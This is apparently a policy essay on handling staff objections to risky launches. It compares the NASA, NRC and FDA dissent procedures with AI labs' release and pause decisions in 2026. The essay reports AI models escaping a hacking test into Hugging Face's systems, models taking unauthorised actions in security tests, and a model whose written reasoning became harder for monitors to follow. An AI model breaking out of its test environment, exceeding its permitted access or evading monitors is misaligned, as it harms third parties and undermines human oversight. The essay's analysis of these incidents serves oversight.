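Boisjoly testified that the engineers were expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, when a review normally required proof that it was safe. They could not prove it unsafe that night. Their charts showed the worst damage on the coldest flight, but gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm one, so the link with temperature looked weak. The charts left out the flights with no damage. When the Rogers inquiry included those flights, it found that O-rings had shown heat damage on only four of 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, and on every launch below that. The evidence needed to win the argument already existed, and a day's delay might have given someone time to assemble it.

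The officials who made the final launch decision also did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching, or that its engineers were still opposed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers and engineers had come to accept O-ring damage as normal over several years, and that the case against launching was poorly supported by NASA's usual standards. In her account, the managers did not knowingly break the rules to keep to a schedule. If she is right, a rule that unresolved objections go to the next level might have prevented the disaster, whereas more honest managers would not have.

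### Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. While the crew was in orbit, the team of engineers assigned to assess the damage wanted pictures of the wing, possibly from military satellites or telescopes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later identified three requests for such images, none of which succeeded. The chair of the mission management team asked other managers whether anyone had a formal requirement for pictures, found nobody who did, and ended the effort. The engineers who wanted the pictures had not used the official channel, and she did not consult them.

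The engineers needed pictures to show that the damage was serious, but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for pictures. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the managers' refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to them.

Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry on 1 February, and the seven astronauts died. The investigators concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been challenging but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early in the flight. Asking for pictures would have taken very little effort by comparison. A lab faces a similar choice when an evaluator asks for another week of testing. Because the evaluator is asking for information, the lab should require much less proof than it would for a request to cancel the release.

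### Technical authority and formal dissent

The Columbia investigators recommended an independent technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule, that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA has since changed the arrangement but kept the principle. Engineering, safety and medical officials follow each project, but their authority and funding come from outside it. A project manager who wants to accept a risk to human life needs these officials' agreement and the consent of the people who will take the risk, or of their representative.

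Under NASA's project-management rules, anyone on a team can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. If they file a dissent, they and the manager write a joint account of the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendations. They present it together to the next level of management and technical authority. If time is short, they can present it orally and finish the paperwork later. The dissenter receives the decision, which goes into the project's records, and can appeal it level by level up to NASA's administrator.

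The joint account is an especially good idea. Anyone writing one on the night before the Challenger launch would probably have noticed that most of the flights were missing from the charts.

Two shuttle launches give some idea of how the new arrangements worked. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching Discovery because more foam might come off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that further delay would force the remaining flights into a tighter, more dangerous schedule. Scolese and O'Connor accepted the decision because they thought the foam mainly endangered the vehicle rather than the crew. Discovery returned safely, though that is little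 evidence of who was right. Everyone knew who had objected and why the launch went ahead.

In February 2009, engineers were not satisfied that they understood why a fuel-system valve had cracked on an earlier flight. After a day-long review, managers postponed the next launch for more tests, and the shuttle flew in March. Both episodes suggest that objections were reaching top managers. But they are only two launches, at an agency that had recently lost a crew. Harrison's comparison of dissent programmes also found that NASA measured how well its own programme worked only through questions in its safety-culture surveys.

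### Eteplirsen

The FDA's best-documented dispute concerned eteplirsen, a drug made by Sarepta Therapeutics for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease gradually destroys the muscles of young boys and usually kills them by early adulthood. Their bodies make almost none of a protein called dystrophin, and eteplirsen was meant to help some of them make a shortened version of it.

The main study had only 12 patients. After about three and a half years of treatment, their dystrophin averaged 0.93% of the normal level. In another study, the average for 12 boys rose from 0.16% to 0.44% in 48 weeks. US law lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that patients benefit, if the drug changes something that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The dispute was about whether such tiny amounts of dystrophin met that standard.

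The FDA's reviewers thought they did not. In April 2016 a committee of outside advisers agreed, by seven votes to six. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the review, wrote a long memo against approval. Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug centre, overruled him in July. She argued in a memo that even a small increase might help, and that the law allowed flexibility for a fatal disease with no good treatment.

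Unger appealed within days. A scientific dispute board from outside the drug centre, under the agency's acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, reviewed the case. It looked mainly at whether the centre had handled the disagreement properly. The board reported that Woodcock had been unusually involved from an early stage and had made clear that she intended to approve the drug before the reviewers finished their work. Borio also shared Unger's doubts about the evidence. But the decision belonged to the commissioner, Robert Califf, who on 16 September deferred to Woodcock's judgement and authority. The FDA approved the drug three days later and published the memos, the appeal, the board's report and Califf's decision.

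Later evidence supports Unger's side more than Woodcock's, though it has not settled the matter. European regulators refused to approve eteplirsen in 2018. The FDA had required a further trial to confirm that the drug worked, with a final report due in 2021, but Sarepta missed the deadline. Some studies, several of them sponsored by the company, found that treated boys declined more slowly than untreated boys whose records came from other sources, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. In November 2025, Sarepta announced that a placebo-controlled trial of two closely related drugs had missed its main goal. This evidence does not prove that eteplirsen is useless, and a small chance of benefit may have been worth taking for a family with a dying child.

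The process worked fairly well as a way of hearing dissent. Unger's argument reached the top of the agency in his own words, the agency held off approval for about two months while others considered his argument, and he received written reasons. He continued to run a drug-review office afterwards. The appeal was weaker than it looked, because Califf deferred heavily to the judgement of the person whose decision he was reviewing. If an appeal body assumes that the decider was right, an objector has to show that the decision was unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that it was probably wrong.

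### The procedures compared

| | NRC, before a decision | NRC, after a decision | NASA | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | Written evaluation, if the dissenter asks for one | Written decision with reasons | Recorded decision, given to the dissenter | Written reasons when a decider rejects the reviewers' recommendation |
| Independence of the reviewer | An executive above the signer | A mostly outside panel advises; the office's own head usually decides | Next level of management, with a separately funded technical authority | A board from outside the centre advises; the commissioner decides |
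| Time limit | None, but the document normally waits | Goal of 135 business days, plus 77 for an appeal | None fixed; an oral route for urgent cases | About two months for eteplirsen |
| Publication | Management decides | Management decides | Kept in the project's records | Full file published for eteplirsen |
| Protection | Rules forbid reprisal, but many staff fear it | The same | Harrison reports an option to dissent anonymously | Harrison reports an ombudsman who handles dissents |

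All of these procedures require some kind of answer to a dissent, and that may be the easiest part for a lab to copy. Independence is harder to copy. The NRC's panel is the most carefully balanced reviewer of the four, but it only advises, and the office that made the original decision usually makes the final one. Only NASA gives safety officials separate funding.

Publishing dissents may help more than its minor role in the rules suggests. According to Harrison, the FDA's staff survey results improved after the agency made differing opinions much more visible, and Harrison recommended that the NRC make its outcomes more visible too. Employees can then read about earlier dissents and see whether the agency answered them seriously.

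A common complaint about the NRC's two processes is that they are slow. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about them, and the agency's tracking data confirmed those about delay. Harrison's interviewees wanted the effort spent on each case to match its importance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, made a similar recommendation after a workshop on reforming the agency. Answering minor objections quickly also leaves more time for serious ones. But someone has to judge how serious an objection is before anyone has investigated it, and on the night before the Challenger launch, the managers would probably have called the engineers' objection minor.

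### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

The NRC and the FDA judge other organisations' products. An FDA reviewer who opposes a drug costs its manufacturer money, whereas an evaluator at an AI lab who opposes a release costs their own employer money and perhaps lowers the value of their own shares. Company fees fund much of both regulators' work, but reviewers get no share of sales. NASA is more like a lab because it operates what it judges, and its failures were the deadliest of those described here.

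All three agencies also answer to people outside them. They have inspectors general, Congress can summon their leaders, and federal law gives their employees some protection as whistleblowers. Much of what outsiders know about fear at the NRC comes from an internal study that David Lochbaum, the critic who wrote about Palo Verde, obtained with a public-records request. Nobody can make such a request to a private lab. One in eight NRC employees was afraid to use the agency's forms and panels even with these outside checks in place, and a lab that copied only the forms and panels would lack the checks.

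Unger and Woodcock disagreed about whether the evidence met a standard that Congress had written and neither of them could change. A lab mostly writes its own standard, so executives who are losing an argument about whether a model meets it may be able to revise it.

AI labs also face competition. Another lab may release a similar model within weeks, whereas the NRC's panel can deliberate without a rival regulator licensing the reactor first. A six-month process could outlast the commercial life of the disputed model. Labs also have trade secrets, and a detailed dissent might explain how to get round a safeguard. These are good reasons to remove passages from a published dissent or delay its release, but not to withhold it entirely, since the NRC and the FDA both handle companies' confidential information and still release redacted files.

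Finally, astronauts know the danger and accept it. Most of the people a dangerous model could harm have not agreed to the risk, which is an argument for making a lab's process stricter than NASA's, at least in this respect.

### An appeal that takes two weeks

A lab could keep the useful parts of these procedures and run them much faster. Suppose an evaluator still objects after the decider has answered a minority report. The evaluator has one working day to appeal. A panel of three people from outside the launch team, one chosen from the evaluator's list, then spends five working days on the disputed point. On the first day, the two sides write a joint page on what they agree on and what evidence would settle the rest. After the panel reports, the decider has one day to accept its findings or explain in writing why not. If the evaluator is still not satisfied, a board committee has three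 days to decide.

The full appeal takes ten working days, during which the release waits. At the earlier figure of $300 million a month, that delay would cost about $140 million, which would be worth paying if the appeal lowered the chance of a $200 billion disaster by at least about 1 in 1,400. Many appeals would end sooner, because the joint page would reveal a misunderstanding or the panel would find a test that both sides accepted. To stop people from appealing just to delay a launch, the panel could dismiss a case on its second day if the objection repeated an earlier one without new evidence. The NRC has a similar rule.

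The lab should also decide in advance what the committee will review. Part-time directors would struggle to repeat a technical evaluation, but they can judge whether the decider's reasons answer the objection and whether the panel had the time and data it needed. If the answer to either question is no, they should send the decision back and keep the release on hold. When the panel and the decider disagree about the danger itself, the committee should not do what Califf did and simply defer to the decider. It could follow the panel unless the decider shows why the panel is wrong.

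Some releases, such as a repair to a safeguard that attackers are already bypassing, can't wait ten days. The NRC's exception for urgent documents is a reasonable precedent. The decider could go ahead after consulting someone who has no responsibility for the launch, and the appeal would continue afterwards. This exception should apply only to changes the lab can reverse, which excludes publishing a model's weights.

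## When labs held models back in 2026

Appeals and minority reports matter most when the person deciding wants to go ahead with a release. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to wait more than once, by pausing training, keeping a model from the general public or postponing launches. If staff objections caused any of these delays, that would be good evidence that the labs' procedures work. But outsiders know the reasons mostly from the companies' own announcements, which do not mention any internal objection.

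### From the Hugging Face breach to Astra's release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that the test would show what they could do. The models broke out of the test and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, which detected and contained the attack. OpenAI then traced the attack to its test. Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, was not involved.

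OpenAI's posts give this sequence:

- Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra.
- On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.
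- On 18 August it disclosed the two-week pause. Many workloads were still on hold, as was its largest planned run of reinforcement learning.
- On 28 August it restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements, while holding back some smaller experiments.
- On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating.
- On 3 September it released Astra, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

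OpenAI was making at least three separate decisions. It had to judge whether its research systems were secure enough to train any strong model, whether work on Astra could continue, and whether to release Astra to the public. The large training run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so the release six days later did not depend on it.

OpenAI published fairly detailed evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. Astra did far better than Sol on that test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

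The safeguards had improved too. In a set of jailbreak tests, Sol refused 59% of the forbidden requests and Astra refused 91.5%, leaving about one in twelve for OpenAI's other protections to catch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged restricting access would also prevent some legitimate work by people trying to fix security flaws.

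### What is known about dissent at OpenAI

OpenAI used "we" throughout these posts and did not name the person who made each decision. The posts do not give the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on Astra or mention any disagreement among its members. OpenAI had promised to take its review of the Hugging Face breach to the group and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but only after completing it.

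*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) comes closest to reporting dissent. It quotes an unnamed source who described "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers" after the breach. That is believable, but one anonymous remark doesn't show that a researcher objected to a particular decision, or that an objection changed one.

More than 1,100 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result. The letter may have made it easier for executives to pause, but it is weak evidence that staff changed executives' minds, because OpenAI's chief scientist,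 Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours.

### Astra's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Models such as Astra write out their reasoning as they work, in a chain of thought. OpenAI's monitoring systems scan it for signs that a model is about to do something unauthorised. In its launch summary, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because its written reasoning was a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to avoid detection. In other tests, Astra complied with security restrictions better than Sol did. OpenAI said it took the trend in monitorability seriously and was still investigating it.

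Outside critics were already worried. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) relays a report by The Information that part of Astra used a more efficient design, in which the model does some of its reasoning without putting it into words. Pachocki and several colleagues replied that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the design, and called strengthening it a core goal of OpenAI's research. OpenAI's launch summary did not attribute the decline to the design.

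Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company had apparently crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He noted that investigators had relied on the models' written reasoning to work out what happened at Hugging Face. Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other labs copying the design and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

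Pachocki and these critics could both be right, since Astra's reasoning might be readable enough for now while the industry moves in a dangerous direction. A release review is badly suited to dealing with a gradual trend, because each model may be only slightly harder to monitor than the last, so no single launch seems to justify a halt.

### Did the written threshold make the difference?

OpenAI delayed Astra because of a written threshold for hacking ability. It had no threshold for monitorability and released Astra with a disclosure. One explanation for the different responses is that only hacking ability had a threshold. If so, a safety researcher might achieve more by getting a concern written into the framework than by arguing about it before each launch.

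OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly supports this. It lists the undermining of safeguards among the subjects that OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for. An adviser worried about Astra's hacking could cite a definition of Critical, but one worried about its written reasoning had no equivalent definition to cite.

However, the framework did cover monitorability indirectly. A Critical rating meant that OpenAI needed safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself as well as against malicious users. OpenAI calls the ability to detect and contain such actions a second layer of defence, after training the model to behave well. An adviser could therefore have argued that a model that was harder to monitor lacked adequate safeguards. Since the framework sets no minimum for monitoring, the argument would have rested on judgement alone. It is not publicly known whether anyone made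 it.

The threshold explains only part of the delay. OpenAI linked the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face breach, which was unrelated to Astra's rating, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The rating and the breach probably both contributed, and OpenAI has not said how much each mattered.

OpenAI also used judgment in applying the threshold. It began restricting work on Astra when it could not rule out a Critical rating, which was earlier than required by its promise to halt development of Critical models. But it let work continue wherever the new security controls were in place, so it never halted development completely.

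OpenAI might have treated the two concerns differently for several other reasons. The evidence about hacking was stronger, because Astra had produced working attacks and other OpenAI models had just broken into a real company. Hacking was also easier to address, because OpenAI could add filters and restrict access within weeks. Making a model's reasoning easier to read might mean training it again, so a short delay would have achieved little. The hacking concern was also politically prominent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI told the US administration about its plans to delay. And if Astra's new design was partly why its reasoning was hard to read, giving up that design would have made Astra more expensive to run.

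All of these explanations fit what happened, and one release is not enough evidence to choose between them. The sycophantic update of 2025 also fits the threshold explanation, because OpenAI released it despite testers' doubts, which weren't backed by measurements. But Anthropic's treatment of its Mythos models shows that a lab can hold a model back even when no written rule requires it.

### Mythos and the missing rule

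Before the public knew of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic delayed wide use of the model by its own staff for a 24-hour alignment review. It was the company's first review of this kind, prompted by early signs in training that suggested unusually strong abilities. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. The first version passed, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026.

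The review lasted only a day, but it came before the decision it was meant to inform. It couldn't catch everything. In its system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic acknowledged finding mistakes late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would release Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, for defensive security work. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic reasoned that defenders could use this ability to repair software, but that general access would also help attackers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Simon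 Willison (2026) agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare.

Anthropic said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision. The company had assessed the catastrophic risks covered by the policy and concluded that they remained low. Its executives therefore used their discretion to be more cautious than the policy required. This is a good argument for leaving executives some discretion, since no policy can list every danger in advance.

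The footnote also shows a gap in the policy. Anthropic considered the hacking risk serious enough to keep its best model from most customers, but an employee could not have used the policy to demand this. If the chief executive had been less worried, that employee would have had to rely on persuasion.

Anthropic invited internal feedback on its experts' findings before the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination about risk. It also let its technical staff and an internal Stress-Testing Team read the passages it removed from the public version of a separate report on alignment risk. Anthropic has not said who made the release decision or whether anyone objected to it. Someone could also have objected to the delay, reasonably arguing that thousands more defenders needed the model.

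The hold on general access ended on 9 June, after about two months, when Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 was for trusted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Fable had the same weights, but filters passed requests about hacking and some other dangerous subjects to a weaker model. General access became possible because the safeguards had improved, even though the underlying model was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. After tests that included outside attempts to break its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic judged that doing so was extremely difficult, though not impossible.

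Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, the model might bring back the risks that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. The US government then placed its own restrictions on Fable.

### Anthropic pauses training

In August, OpenAI's training pause put pressure on Anthropic to explain why it had not announced one. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training.

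In July, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that for several weeks afterwards, the company stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments to train unreleased models. It also paused outside cybersecurity tests of those models and, briefly, its own tests. By the start of September, most of the training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

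The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. This is a sensible way to end a pause, because managers can't declare the problem solved when they want their engineers back. But Gizmodo noted that Anthropic had not said when the outside tests would resume.

Anthropic's pause may well have been in force when the company was explaining why it did not need one like OpenAI's. The two statements could be consistent if Anthropic meant only that it did not need a broader pause. Still, outsiders can infer little from a lab's silence. Until September, someone comparing the two companies would have concluded that only OpenAI had stopped any training.

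### The November pauses

On 30 November, Amodei announced several measures that news reports sometimes treated as one. Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which pushed back some launches. It had also limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei on the last two measures in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

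These measures address different risks. A pause on general release reduces misuse by the public but doesn't prevent a model from misbehaving inside the lab. Postponing training delays the more powerful model and gives Anthropic time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei attributed the training delay to a "higher standard of safety", not to a specific incident. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, and planned to try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors.

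The pauses had exceptions. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that Anthropic's existing models stayed available. The release pause applied to general access. Anthropic (2026) has promised members of its special access programme "new models moving forward", so some vetted customers may receive models that the public cannot use.

Amodei presented the measures as the company's decisions and did not say who had proposed or opposed them. The Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve such decisions, so should have been involved. The company has not disclosed whether the officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for the delay or was only told about it.

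The decision is also somewhat at odds with Anthropic's explanation for why, in February, it dropped its general promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had said that it did not make sense "to make unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead", according to The Next Web. Yet in November Anthropic delayed training unilaterally. Its leaders were evidently willing to pause alone, but not to commit to doing so in advance.

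### Commercial motives

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. The rise does not show that Amodei paused to please investors, and the pause may not have caused it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions unconfirmed rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could also have affected the price.

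Critics had questioned Amodei's motives before. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that his proposals for regulation would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to an earlier Amodei essay by pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf's main objection is about whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, so it holds even if Amodei is sincere.

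Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term. But he says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are hard to see from outside.

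The delay was a real concession, since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, but it was small compared with Anthropic's speed-up. The research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year that included six weeks of no progress would still bring about 1.8 times as much improvement as a year at the old rate (2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.8). This calculation overstates the delay's effect, because other work continued during those weeks.

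A self-interested pause can protect the public as well as a selfless one, but the motive matters more for predicting the lab's next decision. If Anthropic pauses partly because caution attracts staff, customers and investors, it may be less willing to pause when caution would drive them away.

### The cases compared

| | Trigger | Who decided | Evidence published | Condition for resuming or releasing |
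|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses, from July | The Hugging Face breach, then Astra's possible Critical rating | Not disclosed | Accounts of the breach and the new controls; outside analyses | New security and monitoring requirements for each workload |
| Astra's release, August to September | The possible, then confirmed, Critical rating | Not disclosed; the framework gives the decision to the chief executive or a delegate | Hacking and safeguard tests; the decline in monitorability | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
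| Mythos Preview, April to June | Hacking ability found in testing | Not disclosed | A system card and a separate report on alignment risk | General access came with new filters on a later model |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer | Unauthorised actions by its models during tests | Not disclosed | The company's account, with a review by METR to follow | Manual review or better monitoring for the riskiest environments |
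| Anthropic's November pauses | No specific incident, according to Amodei | Amodei announced them; no other decider named | Amodei's essay | Better misuse filters for releases; "satisfied" executives for training |

The conditions for resuming differ most in how easy they are to check. An engineer can check whether a workload runs in an isolated environment, and a colleague who disagrees can point to specific evidence. An objector would find it much harder to show that Amodei's standard for January, "satisfied with our safety and security progress", had not been met. The companies judged for themselves whether they had met their conditions, although outside groups tested some of the models and reviewed some of the incidents.

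### How much a voluntary pause reveals

These decisions show that leaders at both labs were willing to accept some delay and expense. They also show that executives with discretion can act quickly. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra the day after reaching it, without waiting for a committee to agree that the model was definitely Critical. The pauses also left lasting safeguards, such as wider monitoring and stricter isolation of research systems, which can protect against later models even if executives are no longer worried.

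These cases show much less about what happens to an objection that the chief executive does not share, because neither Amodei nor Altman needed an evaluator to tell him that there was a problem. Amodei had been calling publicly for a slower pace since September, and Altman had said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab with strong procedures pauses 90% of the time when it should, whatever its chief executive wants. A lab with weak procedures pauses 80% of the time if its chief executive is worried, but only 10% if the chief executive is eager to launch. When a worried chief executive pauses, an observer learns almost nothing about the lab's procedures, because a pause is only about 1.1 times as likely at the strong lab (0.9/0.8). If the chief executive wanted to launch, a pause is nine times as likely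 at the strong lab (0.9/0.1).

Adler told Fortune that the summer pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A voluntary pause is hard to predict because whoever starts it can also end it early or decide not to pause next time.

The most informative cases would be launches that a chief executive wanted and someone else delayed. The two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally requested might be examples, but the public does not know which models they concerned or whether Altman wanted to release them sooner.

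## Protecting people who object and checking from outside

An employee usually has to object before anyone can delay a launch that the chief executive wants, and objecting is personally risky. Suppose an evaluator holds $2 million in unvested shares and thinks that filing an objection brings a 5% chance of dismissal. Objecting then has an expected cost of $100,000, not counting any damage to the evaluator's career. If the objection prevents a disaster, nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. So even a lab with an excellent appeal procedure could receive very few appeals.

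Staff who object to a release need protection that doesn't depend on the goodwill of the executives they are contradicting, and someone outside the company has to check whether they feel able to speak up. A lab can't rely on telling staff they are free to disagree, because people who fear their employer are unlikely to tell their employer so. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, reports having evidence that many of these people don't know, understand or trust their employers' policies on raising concerns. A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it is to judge a company's openness without protection for staff or an outside check.

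### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and on keeping models' written reasoning readable. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases.

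Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and later described a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a thorough investigation found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

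The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason only in conversation. By his account, the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details of what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove that access when she asked. She says she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

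On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They deny leaking the news report about Astra's less readable design. They also dispute that the rules were clear, writing that the breach investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They ask OpenAI to honour its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep its models' reasoning monitorable, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

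OpenAI replied that it agreed with these recommendations. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also released a memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

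OpenAI has not identified the information, the recipients or the policies, or said who made the decision, all of which would help an outsider judge the dispute. It is also not publicly known whether any of the three oversight bodies reviewed the dismissals. METR declined to comment. OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, because describing the information could disclose it again, and employers seldom discuss former staff in detail. The researchers also have an interest in how people see their conduct, and they may not know everything the investigation found.

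At least one disagreement should be easy to resolve. Someone with access to the dated documents and the messages could probably find out in a day or two whether OpenAI had a written rule on what staff could tell METR at the time Korbak was talking to METR.

Later events fit both accounts. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access. In November OpenAI chose METR as one of four outside assessors, so the first fear was mistaken. The assessors' access was narrower than the company had promised, though this could have happened without the dismissals.

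Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, its remaining staff don't know which act led to the dismissals. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information and that at least two of them dealt with outsiders as part of their work. A cautious employee will avoid anything that seems similar, perhaps including answering an evaluator's question.

### Writing the rules before enforcing them

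OpenAI could have avoided much of this with a few pages of rules on contact with outside evaluators. The rules would name the employees who may speak to each evaluator, list the kinds of information they may share freely, and name a person who must decide on anything else within one working day. The lab should not punish an employee who asked that person and followed the answer, even if the answer turned out to be wrong. New rules would apply only from the day the lab published them. In an emergency, such as the weeks after a breach, the lab could start with half a page and add to it.

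OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) counts "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct but does not explain who can authorise a disclosure to an evaluator. Staff may report concerns to an outside authority without telling the company first, but the policy's examples are regulators, law enforcement and legislators, which do not include evaluators such as METR. OpenAI may have unpublished rules on evaluators, and publishing them would support its case.

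A lab should also have someone independent review the dismissal of anyone who works mainly on safety or has filed a dissent in the past year. The board's safety committee could appoint an outside employment lawyer, who would have perhaps five working days to check whether the evidence supports the stated reason and whether the lab has dismissed people in other departments for the same thing. The employee would receive the reason in writing and could answer it. If the lab feared theft, it could cut off the employee's access at once and keep paying them until the review ended.

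The review would make safety staff somewhat harder to dismiss, including those who deserve dismissal, and an employee expecting a bad appraisal might file a dissent to gain protection. The lawyer should therefore examine only the reason for the dismissal and give nobody immunity. The review would also help an honest company. OpenAI could have announced that an outside lawyer had seen the evidence and confirmed the violations. That would have been more persuasive than a statement on social media and would have disclosed nothing sensitive.

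### When dissent leaves the company

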